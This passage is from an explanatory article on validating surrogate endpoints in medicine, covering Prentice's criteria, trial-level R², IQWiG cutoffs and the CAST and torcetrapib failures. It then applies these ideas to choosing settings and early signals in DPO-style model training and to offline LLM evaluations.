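where $g$ is the slope of $T$ on $S$ among patients in the same group. Split the slope into $k$, the part that comes from $S$ influencing $T$, and $c$, the part that comes from common causes. The total effect on the outcome is $d_T=k\,d_S+b$, where $b$ is whatever the drug does by other routes. Substituting gives

$$r=b-c\,d_S.$$

Without common causes, $r$ equals $b$, which is what the criterion is supposed to measure. Common causes can make a surrogate fail the criterion when it carries the entire effect, or pass when it carries none of it. The 16 patients could be an example of a surrogate that passes without carrying any of the effect. Suppose the surrogate has no influence on the outcome ($k=0$), general health produces the whole slope ($c=2$), and the drug adds four points to the outcome by a separate route ($b=4$). Then $r=4-2\times 2=0$, and every number in the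 first patient table stays the same. A second drug that raised $S$ just as much but lacked the separate route would not change $T$.

Meeting Prentice's criteria supports a claim about only one treatment in one trial, and that claim depends on the early measurement and the outcome having no important common causes. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes requiring the early measurement to capture the treatment's full effect on the outcome as a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

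### The proportion of effect explained

In 1992 Freedman and colleagues suggested replacing the pass-or-fail test with an estimate of how much of the treatment effect the surrogate explains:

$$PE=1-\frac{r}{d_T}=\frac{g\,d_S}{d_T}.$$

A perfect surrogate has a $PE$ of 1. In the three versions of the invented trial, $PE$ is 1, 0.8 and 1.33. The last value is above 1 because the drug does harm outside the surrogate, so the effect through the surrogate is larger than the drug's total effect. Despite its name, $PE$ isn't a proportion, because it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. This happens with real data too. Buyse and colleagues got 1.34 for the two large ovarian cancer trials, with a confidence interval of 0.73 to 1.95, and Molenberghs reports −0.94 for a schizophrenia study.

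$PE$ is also very imprecise when the treatment effect on the true outcome is small, because it divides by that effect. For advanced colorectal cancer, Molenberghs gives an estimate of 0.51 with a confidence interval from −4.97 to 5.99. If the slope $g$ differs between the treatment groups, $PE$ has no single value. That difference became significant when Buyse and colleagues added two smaller trials to the ovarian cancer data. Common causes of the surrogate and the true outcome also bias $PE$, because they affect $g$. In the version of the 16-patient trial where the surrogate has no influence on the true outcome, $PE$ is still 1.

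Buyse and Molenberghs proposed two replacements in 1998. The first is the relative effect, $d_T/d_S$, which is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. The second is the correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients in the same treatment group. For the ovarian cancer trials, these were 0.65 and 0.94. A researcher could multiply the effect on progression in a new trial by 0.65 to predict the effect on survival, but only by assuming that the ratio stays the same, which one trial can't test. Molenberghs compares relying on one trial to fitting a regression line through the origin and a single point.

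### Principal stratification

Some statisticians deal with common causes by changing which patients they compare. *Informed decision-making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) describes principal stratification, a method Frangakis and Rubin introduced in 2002. Each patient has two potential surrogate values, one if given the drug and one if given the placebo. Random assignment doesn't affect that pair of values, so researchers could in principle group patients by the pair, as they might by age, and compare drug and placebo outcomes within each group.

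*Hard, harder, hardest* explains that if a surrogate is good, the drug should do little or nothing for patients whose surrogate it wouldn't change, and should have some effect on the others. This comparison could expose the false surrogate in the 16-patient trial if some patients' surrogates didn't respond to the drug.

Each patient gets only one of the two treatments, so one value of the pair is always missing and nobody can tell which patients belong to which set. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that estimating the effects requires assumptions that no real-world experiment could prove false. At the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen raised the first of these problems against an HIV vaccine analysis, which measured the amount of virus in people who would have become infected with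 or without the vaccine. Devan Mehrotra defended the method, which he had used as the main analysis of a major trial.

If we accept its assumptions, principal stratification can therefore support a causal claim about a treatment that researchers have already tested. It doesn't by itself show that the surrogate will work in the next trial. Frangakis and Rubin listed good prediction in future studies as a separate requirement.

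### From one trial to many

Daniels and Hughes in 1997, and then Buyse and colleagues, instead collected many randomized trials and checked whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. Differences among patients that affect both the surrogate and the outcome are much less of a problem here, because randomization balances them between the groups in each trial and so keeps them from biasing either estimated effect.

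The model of Buyse and colleagues has two levels. The first describes patient $j$ in trial $i$:

$$S_{ij}=\mu_{S,i}+d_{S,i}Z_{ij}+e_{S,ij},\qquad T_{ij}=\mu_{T,i}+d_{T,i}Z_{ij}+e_{T,ij}.$$

Each trial has its own averages and its own treatment effects, and the errors $e$ are the differences between patients that remain. The second level describes how the pair of effects $(d_{S,i},\,d_{T,i})$ varies from trial to trial. Each level has its own measure of association:

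$$R^2_{\text{indiv}}=\mathrm{Corr}(e_S,e_T)^2,\qquad R^2_{\text{trial}}=\mathrm{Corr}(d_S,d_T)^2.$$

The individual-level association is high if, among patients on the same treatment, those with a better surrogate also have a better outcome. The trial-level association is high if the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome. (The fullest version of $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ also uses each trial's average surrogate score in the placebo group.) Daniels and Hughes modeled only the second level, as a line with scatter around it:

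$$d_{T,i}=\lambda_0+\lambda_1 d_{S,i}+u_i.$$

In their version, a useful surrogate has a nonzero slope $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_0=0$, so a zero effect on the surrogate predicts a zero effect on the outcome. A perfect surrogate also has no scatter.

Only the trial-level association justifies predicting a treatment's effect. In the 16-patient trial, $R^2_{\text{indiv}}$ is 0.8 whether the surrogate carries the drug's whole effect or none of it. *Validation of surrogate endpoints using meta-analyses of individual patient data* repeats an older warning that "a correlate does not make a surrogate".

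Molenberghs lists estimates of both measures for several diseases.

| Disease | Surrogate | True outcome | $R^2_{\text{indiv}}$ | $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced ovarian cancer | time to progression | survival | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Advanced colorectal cancer | time to progression | survival | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Macular degeneration | vision at 6 months | vision at 1 year | 0.48 | 0.69 |

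The same surrogate looks excellent in one cancer and mediocre in another. Buyse and colleagues also examined macular degeneration, an eye disease, where the surrogate and the outcome were the same measurement taken six months apart. They still judged both associations too weak for the early measurement to be reliable.

The ovarian cancer figure of 0.94 is less reliable than it looks. There were only four trials, so the analysis treated most of the treatment centers as separate trials. This gave 50 units, some with as few as two patients. In such small centers, patients who happen to do well can raise the estimated effects on both progression and survival. This alone could produce a high correlation between the estimates, even if the true effects were unrelated. A model that separates true effects from chance gave a similar figure, 0.95, but with a standard error of 0.098 instead of 0.017.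 All the centers compared the same two treatments, so the data can't show whether the relationship holds for others.

### Six trials on one plot

Suppose six trials each tested a different drug of the same class against a placebo. The figures below are invented, and the trials are large enough that chance differences between patients don't matter.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
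| Delay in progression (months) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Added survival (months) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

In the plot, each `o` is a trial, plotted to the nearest half month. Each `x` is the lower end of the 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the survival effect of a new drug with that delay in progression.

```
Added survival (months)
 4.0 |                              o     o
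 3.5 |
 3.0 |
 2.5 |                  o                 x
 2.0 |                        o     x
 1.5 |
 1.0 |                        x
 0.5 |      o     o     x
 0.0 |----------------------------------------
-0.5 |            x
-1.0 |
-1.5 |      x
            1     2     3     4     5     6
              Delay in progression (months)
```

The best-fitting line is $d_T=0.8\,d_S-0.5$, and $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ is 0.91. The trials scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 0.52 months. For a drug that delays progression by two months, the line predicts 1.1 months of added survival, but the prediction interval goes down to −0.5 months, so the drug might shorten lives.

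Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a measure for this situation. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit on the true outcome at a stated level of confidence. On the plot, it is the point where the lower end of the prediction interval crosses zero:

$$0.8\,d_S-0.5-2.78\times 0.52\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{6}+\frac{(d_S-3.5)^2}{17.5}}=0.$$

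The 2.78 is the usual multiplier for a 95% interval when a line is fitted to six points. The 3.5 is the average delay across the trials, and the 17.5 measures how spread out the delays are. The solution is about 2.6 months, so a new drug of this class must delay progression by at least that much before anyone can predict longer survival with 95% confidence.

Part of this threshold comes from having only six trials. If the line and the scatter were known exactly, it would be about 1.9 months. Molenberghs separates three sources of error in a prediction: the estimated effect on the surrogate, the estimated line, and the scatter around the line. A larger new trial reduces the first, and more past trials reduce the second. Neither reduces the scatter, which leaves a variance of $(1-R^2_{\text{trial}})$ times the variance of the true effects on survival. *How to use frailtypack for validating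 failure-time surrogate endpoints* (Sofeu and Rondeau, 2020) reports that Gail and colleagues raised this as a problem with using $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ to assess a surrogate. Enrolling enough patients can make the error arbitrarily small in a trial that measures survival directly, but not in one that measures only the surrogate. Partly in response, Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect, which builds the remaining uncertainty into the threshold.

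We can also test the surrogate by hiding one trial's survival result, predicting it from the other trials, and repeating this for every trial. If we hide trial 6, the prediction from the other five is 4.5 months of added survival, with an interval from 1.9 to 7.2. The actual gain of 4.1 months falls inside the interval, but the interval is so wide that this is weak evidence for the surrogate.

Real trials are smaller, and their estimates of both effects contain error. In their 2026 guidance, Bujkiewicz and colleagues call an unweighted regression like this one unsuitable for real data. They recommend models that account for these errors and for the correlation between them within each trial.

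### The cutoffs that assessors use

Health technology assessors advise on whether a health system should pay for an approved drug. Most of them rank the evidence for a surrogate in three levels, from weakest to strongest: a plausible biological mechanism, an association among patients, and an association between treatment effects across randomized trials. But Weir and Taylor cite a survey in which only 29 of 73 agencies had guidance that mentioned surrogates.

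Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) is the only agency with numerical cutoffs, which it published in *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011). If the validation study is highly reliable, a trial-level correlation $R$ of at least 0.85 ($R^2_{\text{trial}}$ of about 0.72) proves that the surrogate is valid, and a correlation of 0.7 or less ($R^2_{\text{trial}}$ of about 0.49) proves that it isn't. To meet the 0.85 cutoff, the correlation's whole 95% confidence interval must be at or above 0.85.

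Between the two cutoffs, IQWiG compares the drug's effect on the surrogate with the surrogate threshold effect. Suppose a new drug in the example delays progression by 4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 5.8 and an 80% interval from 2.8 to 5.2. The 95% interval includes values below the threshold of 2.6 months, so there is no proof of a survival benefit. The 80% interval lies entirely above the threshold, which IQWiG accepts as an "indication", a weaker grade of evidence.

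The six trials may not get that far. Their correlation is 0.955, but with so few trials the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 0.995. Weir and Taylor's summary of the rules applies the 0.7 cutoff to the lower end of the interval, which would make the surrogate invalid. In *Surrogatvalidierung durch Korrelation und Surrogate Threshold Effect*, Gillhaus, Goertz and colleagues (2017) count a correlation as low only if the whole interval is below 0.7, which would leave the surrogate's validity unclear and allow the threshold comparison. Their reading makes more sense, because otherwise a surrogate could be ruled invalid just for lack of data.

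Gillhaus and colleagues, some of whom worked for the drug company Pfizer, object that the standard is almost impossible to meet. In their simulations, a set of five trials with a true correlation of 0.9 met the 0.85 cutoff less than 6% of the time. Meeting it 80% of the time required 25 trials and a true correlation of 0.95.

Buch and Schönstein (2025), who work for another drug company, Boehringer Ingelheim, found in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment* that the threshold comparison succeeds more often. With five trials of 1,000 patients each, and drugs that cut the rates of both progression and death by 30%, it produced a proof about 40% of the time. They set the true correlation at 0.85, which is the cutoff itself, so the correlation test could succeed only about 2.5% of the time however many trials there were. This setup favors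 the threshold comparison, but the general point about small numbers of trials holds. That doesn't make the standard wrong, because five trials are weak evidence about a relationship between trials.

A better objection is that a correlation depends on which trials are available. Suppose the six drugs had delayed progression by between 2.25 and 4.75 months instead of 1 to 6, with the same regression line and the same scatter around it. $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ would drop from 0.91 to 0.72, but the surrogate would predict about as well as before, since the surrogate threshold effect would rise only from 2.6 to 2.7 months. This supports advisers to NICE, the British assessor, who suggest that correlation cutoffs may be unnecessary and that assessors should look at the predictions and their uncertainty. IQWiG itself acknowledges that no cutoff is generally accepted.

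In practice, few surrogates meet a strict standard. *Review of Surrogate Endpoints' Acceptance Trends in German HTA* counted 151 German assessments between 2011 and mid-2025 that referred to surrogates. Across all of them, the authorities accepted only six different surrogates. Regulators have been more lenient. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 FDA cancer drug authorizations based on surrogates. Of these, 61% had no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival, and only 5% had a consistently high correlation.

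A cutoff can't establish whether a relationship found with one kind of treatment applies to another. IQWiG warns that a surrogate's validity can be specific to a disease and to a type of treatment, and it wants researchers to test and justify applying a surrogate beyond either. In the six-trial example, a drug with a new mechanism could delay progression by five months and still fall far below the line, and researchers couldn't tell this from the plot. Buyse and colleagues call it a "leap of faith" to assume that a new treatment will follow the old relationship. They write that statistics can support this assumption, but that it rests mainly on biology.

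## How have accepted surrogates failed in medicine?

Some surrogates that misled doctors had strong evidence behind them, including large patient studies, genetics and animal experiments. Researchers discovered the failures only when they ran trials that counted heart attacks, fractures or deaths.

### Fewer extra heartbeats, more deaths

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Patients with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, often from a dangerously abnormal heart rhythm (an arrhythmia). Encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors expected the drugs to prevent deaths.

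The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. As *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes, it enrolled patients who had at least six extra beats an hour between six days and two years after a heart attack. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, and only then assigned the patient at random to the drug or a placebo. They stopped both drugs early, after an average of ten months, because of these deaths:

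| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The risk of death was about 2.4 times as high on the drugs. The surrogate had already improved in everyone who entered the comparison, so a failure to suppress the extra beats can't easily explain the result. The drugs probably did harm in some other way, which the researchers couldn't identify. Nonfatal problems such as fainting were equally common in both groups, so monitoring them wouldn't have revealed the danger. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) states that the mistake led to thousands of deaths before anyone discovered it.

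*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a further problem in a smaller trial of lorcainide, another antiarrhythmic drug. After six weeks, 9 of 48 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The researchers had six-week heart recordings for only 58 of the 95 patients. Among those, 2 of 24 on the drug and 13 of 34 on placebo had severe arrhythmias. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was effective against arrhythmias and noted that they hadn't designed the study to assess survival. But the comparison left out half of the drug group, and the missing patients may have had the worst heart rhythms.

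### Better cholesterol, more deaths

People with more high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol, the "good" kind, tend to have less heart disease. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL to low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which helps clog arteries. *Unravelling HDL* reports that in several population studies, people with gene variants that reduce CETP activity had higher HDL, lower LDL and less cardiovascular disease. Blocking CETP also prevented clogged arteries in rabbits, according to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, and torcetrapib, the first drug to block CETP, raised HDL by 60 to 100% in early human studies.

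The ILLUMINATE trial gave 15,067 high-risk patients either atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, or atorvastatin plus torcetrapib. After a year, patients on torcetrapib had 72% higher HDL and 25% lower LDL than at the start. But their rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher than that of patients on atorvastatin alone, and their death rate was 58% higher. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports absolute increases of 1.2 percentage points in events and 0.4 in deaths over a median of 550 days.

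Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. It raised blood pressure in rats too, which don't have CETP, so *High-Density Lipoprotein* concludes that blocking CETP didn't cause the rise. Blood pressure alone doesn't seem to explain the deaths, though. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less. That comparison wasn't randomized, so it doesn't rule out blood pressure as a cause.

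Torcetrapib's side effects might explain the extra deaths, but they explain the missing benefit less convincingly. Evacetrapib, another CETP inhibitor, also improved cholesterol readings, but *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* (Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues) reports major events in 12.9% of patients on the drug and 12.8% on placebo. Dalcetrapib didn't raise blood pressure and still didn't reduce cardiovascular deaths. A fourth drug, anacetrapib, did reduce major coronary events in a 2017 trial, but only by about 9%. Torcetrapib therefore probably failed both because the cholesterol changes helped patients much less than expected and because the drug caused separate harm.

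### Four ways to fail

Fleming and DeMets described four ways a surrogate can mislead in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996), a review that surrogate researchers still cite.

| What goes wrong | Likely error |
|---|---|
| The surrogate goes along with the disease but isn't part of what causes the outcome | Predicts a benefit that doesn't exist |
| The disease harms patients by several routes, and the treatment blocks only the one that involves the surrogate | Overstates the benefit |
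| The treatment works by a route that the surrogate doesn't measure | Misses a real benefit |
| The treatment has other effects, unrelated to the disease process | Misses harm, or sometimes extra benefit |

CAST fits the last row best. Torcetrapib fits it too, and the disappointing results of the other CETP inhibitors suggest that HDL also belongs in the first row. Nobody could have placed these drugs in the table from the surrogate data alone.

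### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen for three reasons: the treatment also affects the outcome directly, the surrogate and the outcome share a common cause, or the people whose surrogate improves are not the people whose outcome depends on it.

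For the first two, we can go back to the invented trial with 16 patients, where the drug's effect on the outcome was $k\,d_S+b$ (the part through the surrogate plus the part by other routes) and the slope among patients on the same treatment was $k+c$, with $c$ coming from common causes. Suppose two new drugs each raise the surrogate by two points:

| Source of the paradox | $k$ | $c$ | $b$ | Slope among patients | Effect on outcome |
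|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 2 | 0 | −5 | 2 | 2 × 2 − 5 = −1 |
| Common cause | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 × 2 = −1 |

In the direct-harm case, raising the surrogate helps, but the drug's other effects do more harm than that good. In the common-cause case, raising the surrogate is slightly harmful, but the harm is hidden because healthier patients score higher on both measures. The two drugs could produce exactly the same trial data.

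Even when a treatment's whole effect passes through the surrogate, which *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* calls perfect surrogacy, the paradox can occur if the treatment changes the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, give an example modeled on antiarrhythmic drugs. Here it is for 1,000 patients, 300 of whom depend on suppression to survive:

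| | 300 dependent patients | 700 other patients | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia suppressed, placebo | 98% | 2% | 31% |
| Arrhythmia suppressed, drug | 79% | 99% | 93% |
| Survival if suppressed | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Survival if not suppressed | 0% | 98% | 69% |
| Survival on placebo | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| Survival on drug | 77% | 99% | 93% |

On average, the drug raises the chance of suppression, the surrogate, by 62 percentage points, and suppression raises the chance of survival by 30 points. Multiplying these effects, we would expect the drug to raise survival by about 19 points, but survival falls by 5. The drug increases suppression mainly in patients who hardly need it and makes it less common among those who do.

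This probably isn't what happened in CAST, because its researchers randomized only patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed.

### Can researchers rule the paradox out?

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together exclude the paradox:

- Within each treatment group, patients with higher surrogate values have a better chance of a good outcome.
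- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upward, or at least never downward.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, those on the treatment do at least as well as those on placebo.

All three examples of the paradox violate the last condition. With the two invented drugs, patients with a surrogate score of 3 have an average outcome of 6 on placebo and 1 on the drug. In the antiarrhythmic example, 97% of patients without suppression survive on placebo and 10% on the drug.

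Checking that condition requires outcome data for the treatment, which researchers don't have when they rely on a surrogate. Hsiao and colleagues developed tests of the conditions for completed studies, but Hsiao and Parast acknowledge that passing these tests is arguably irrelevant. Researchers already know from a completed study whether the treatment helped, and the conditions may still fail in the next study.

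Yin and colleagues give a criterion for ruling out harm without the new drug's outcomes when the surrogate and outcome are both yes-or-no variables. They use placebo outcomes from an earlier study, the new drug's surrogate results, and an estimate of how much the surrogate influences the outcome. If that influence exceeds a threshold, harm is impossible. In the antiarrhythmic example, the threshold is 37 points and the influence is 30, so the drug correctly fails the criterion. The calculation assumes that the drug acts only through the surrogate, which was probably false in CAST. They extend the method to drugs with other effects, but researchers would still need to know the surrogate's causal influence, and causes shared by the surrogate and the outcome make that hard to estimate.

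Another approach is to measure how much the relationship between surrogate and outcome would have to change before a treatment that looks good did harm. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) starts with the relationship in one completed study and generates many altered versions of it. It then applies each version to the surrogate values in a new study to calculate the treatment's effect on the outcome. The share of versions in which the treatment does harm is called the "resilience probability", so a high value is bad despite the name.

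As a simplified example of the method, suppose the old relationship predicts that a new drug will improve the outcome by four points, and that treated patients' true outcome differs from this prediction by a normally distributed error with mean zero. The chance of harm is below 1 in 10,000 if the error's standard deviation is 1 point, 9% if it is 3 points, and 25% if it is 6. The estimated chance of harm therefore depends almost entirely on the standard deviation the researcher assumes, and one completed study can't show which value is realistic.

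Hsiao and Parast reduce this problem by using several completed trials. They estimate the average relationship and how much it varies from trial to trial, then simulate outcomes for the new study. They applied the method to schizophrenia trials. However, the estimate can cover only the kinds of variation seen in the earlier trials. If none of the treatments in those trials had a hidden toxic effect, the method cannot estimate the chance that the next one will.

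No trial shows how one patient would have responded to both drug and placebo, a problem that also limits principal stratification. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses it by considering a range of possible links between the two responses and choosing the version of the surrogate that best predicts individual treatment effects in the worst case. If the data are compatible with the surrogate predicting the wrong direction of effect, the method shrinks the surrogate's measured value toward zero, which amounts to ignoring it. The method can adjust for a new population with a different mix of patients, but it assumes that similar patients respond in the same way in both populations, so it doesn't justify using the surrogate for a drug with a new mechanism.

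More accurate prediction doesn't remove that limit. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, consider an AI model that predicts heart failure from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Even a very accurate model can misjudge a drug if the drug changes the risk in a way the recordings don't capture. They say that testing whether the recordings capture the drug's full effect on risk requires outcomes from treated patients. When this is in doubt, they use a small number of real outcomes to correct the model's bias.

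### Surrogates that held up

Some early approvals based on surrogates turned out well. The FDA approved imatinib for chronic myelogenous leukemia because it improved blood counts and reduced the number of cells with the disease's characteristic chromosome. Later studies found that it also lengthened survival, as Hsiao and Parast note, so waiting for those results would have delayed an effective drug.

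A drug can improve patient outcomes without validating the surrogate used to approve it. The FDA approved Jardiance for type 2 diabetes because it lowered blood glucose, and Hsiao and colleagues cite it as a success because it later reduced cardiovascular deaths. But it may protect the heart mainly through effects other than lowering glucose, in which case another drug that lowers glucose equally might not save lives.

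In cancer, whether a surrogate works can depend on the type of tumor. Progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, has a better record in advanced colorectal cancer than in advanced breast cancer, where it predicts overall survival poorly. Even in colorectal cancer, the evidence is inconclusive. For time to progression, a closely related measure, the trial-level association that Molenberghs reports falls between IQWiG's two cutoffs. In most advanced solid tumors studied using individual patient data, progression-free survival wasn't an acceptable surrogate. One likely reason is that patients often receive other treatments after their cancer progresses, which also affect how long they live.

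We can't use a count of famous cases to estimate how often surrogates fail. Researchers discover a failure only if they later measure the true outcome, and dramatic failures get more attention than successes.

### What a validation covers

The evidence for a surrogate applies to a particular outcome and a particular class of treatments. Denser bones, for example, generally break less easily, and bisphosphonates both increase bone density and prevent common fractures. But in a four-year trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, published in 1990, sodium fluoride raised spinal bone density by 35% without significantly reducing spinal fractures. The women on fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 among those on placebo, probably because the new bone was weaker.

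Whether a surrogate works can depend on which outcome it is meant to predict, even within one class of drugs. Dean and colleagues list bisphosphonates among the failures of surrogates because these drugs increase the risk of atypical fractures. Those fractures are rare, so bone density can miss this harm and still be a useful guide to the common fractures that bisphosphonates prevent.

It is also hard to decide which treatments belong in the same class, because drugs with the same target can affect patients differently. All four CETP inhibitors block the same protein, but one increased deaths, two had no clear benefit and one had a small benefit.

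Doctors can also apply a negative result too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the CAST findings to patients with other heart conditions, including stable coronary artery disease, without direct evidence that flecainide harms them. The trial's results justified a warning for patients like those enrolled, but they don't establish the drug's effect on others.

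## How do the rules for surrogates apply to training runs?

A developer who picks training settings because they improve an early signal is relying on a surrogate, like a doctor who prescribes a drug because it raises HDL. Most of the medical rules apply to training runs once we decide what corresponds to a treatment, a patient and a trial.

### Matching the terms

| Medicine | Direct alignment | Example |
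|---|---|---|
| Treatment | a change of β, loss, learning rate or data | lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Patient | one training run with its own random seed | one run at β = 0.05 |
| Trial | one such intervention, compared with a baseline | five runs at each β, all else equal |
| Surrogate | a signal read early | reward margin after 100 updates |
| True outcome | quality of the final model's responses | how often people prefer them |
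| Class of drugs | intervention class | changes of β on one model and dataset |
| Individual-level association | signal and quality agree among runs with the same settings | at β = 0.05, runs with larger margins end up better |
| Trial-level association | effects on the signal predict effects on quality | changes that raise the margin more improve quality more |

Training runs are a better choice than prompts for the patients, even though a study can evaluate hundreds of prompts. All the prompts go to the same trained model, so they can't show how differently the training might have turned out. The seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed produced roughly twice as much variance as the sampling error that researchers usually quote. DPO runs may vary less. *Continuous-Utility Direct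 Preference Optimization* (2026) repeated its experiments with three seeds and found standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

The table is suited to choosing among runs. When the decision is whether to stop a run, the treatment is further training, so a trial compares a checkpoint with the same model after, say, 100 more updates. The signal is a useful surrogate if the change in it predicts the change in quality.

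Changes to β and changes to the data probably belong in separate intervention classes. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses, unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization. In it, DPO can produce the desired result, the opposite result or no change at all, depending only on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

### Two kinds of surrogacy that don't imply each other

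Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies the medical framework to products built on language models. The surrogate there is an offline evaluation, a score that a company computes before releasing a change. The true outcome comes from an A/B test, which shows users the old or the new version at random. Schultzberg separates four levels of validity:

| Level | Evidence in Schultzberg's setting | Equivalent for a training signal |
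|---|---|---|
| Output | a judge agrees with people about single outputs | the signal ranks single responses as raters do |
| Cross-system | benchmark scores agree with human preferences across models | models with better signals write better responses |
| Unit | surrogate and outcome, measured on the same users, meet Prentice's criteria | the signal captures the intervention's whole effect, run by run |
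| Trial | effects on the score predict effects in A/B tests | changes that improve the signal also improve quality |

Reward accuracy, for example, is only output-level evidence, while choosing between settings requires trial-level evidence.

Prentice's criteria might seem to provide it, but Schultzberg proves that unit-level and trial-level surrogacy are independent, so either can hold without the other. To get the unit level without the trial level, suppose that in each trial

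$$S=d_S Z+\text{noise},\qquad T=kS+\text{noise},$$

where $Z$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the outcome, as before. The effect on the outcome is $k\,d_S$. Four kinds of intervention are equally common:

| Effect on surrogate, $d_S$ | Slope, $k$ | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

The treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, and none of the effects is zero, so every trial meets all four of Prentice's criteria. But the chance that the outcome improves is one half whether the surrogate rises by 1 or by 2.

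This proof requires the slope to change sign between interventions. Over-optimization can cause such a change, because moving further from the reference model improves responses before the peak and makes them worse after it.

For the trial level without the unit level, suppose that each intervention changes the surrogate and the outcome by the same amount $d$, but with unrelated noise in each:

$$S=dZ+e_S,\qquad T=dZ+e_T.$$

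The treatment's effect on the surrogate now perfectly predicts its effect on the outcome. Within a trial, though, treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate reading still differ by $d$ on the outcome, on average, so the surrogate fails Prentice's fourth criterion. A noisy early training signal could also fail this criterion and still rank training settings correctly.

### Mixing intervention classes

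Researchers can learn a trial-level relationship only from past interventions that share it, and the next intervention has to follow it too. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the paper, and gives an example of what happens when it fails. Take two equally common classes of intervention. Within each class, the effects on the surrogate and the outcome are unrelated, and both have a variance of 1. In one class both effects average −3, and in the other both average 3. Pooling the classes adds 9 to each variance and to the covariance, so

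$$R^2_{\text{trial}}=\frac{9^2}{10\times 10}=0.81.$$

With enough interventions, this would pass IQWiG's cutoff of about 0.72, even though the surrogate predicts nothing within either class.

Schultzberg also simulated two classes of changes, one meant to resemble small prompt changes and the other swaps of the underlying model. The squared correlation was 0.72 in the first class, 0.02 in the second, and 0.27 when the two were pooled. A release rule based on the pooled data was supposed to keep harmful changes to 5% of releases, but 10.6% of releases in the second class were harmful.

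The same problem has appeared in direct alignment. Rafailov and colleagues found a weak positive relationship between reward accuracy and win rate for IPO when they combined model sizes, but no discernible relationship within any one size. The combined relationship arose because larger models both fit the preference data better and wrote better summaries.

A signal's relationship to the outcome can even reverse between classes of intervention. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied the gap between training and validation accuracy in ordinary fine-tuning, not preference training. One of its signals measures how much gradients differ between training examples, including in size. When the researchers raised the weight of features unique to single examples from 30% to 70% in synthetic data, the signal's average increase during training went from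 156 to 678, and the final accuracy gap grew from 18.5 to 52.7 percentage points. When they instead made gradient sizes more alike across examples, the gap typically shrank, but the signal ended higher than in matching runs without the intervention in 56 of 60 conditions. Anyone who had learned from the data changes that a higher signal means a larger gap would have misread the gradient changes.

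Schultzberg's test on real data used 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy, which had shown readers competing headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline conveyed what the article offered, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. After a correction for measurement noise, the squared correlation between a headline change's effect on the rating and its effect on clicks was 0.023. Noise doesn't explain the weak correlation, since an estimated 93% of the variation in the rating effects and 74% of the variation in the click effects was real. An editor would need a new headline's rating to rise by 134 points to be 90% confident that it would attract more clicks, which is impossible on the 100-point scale.

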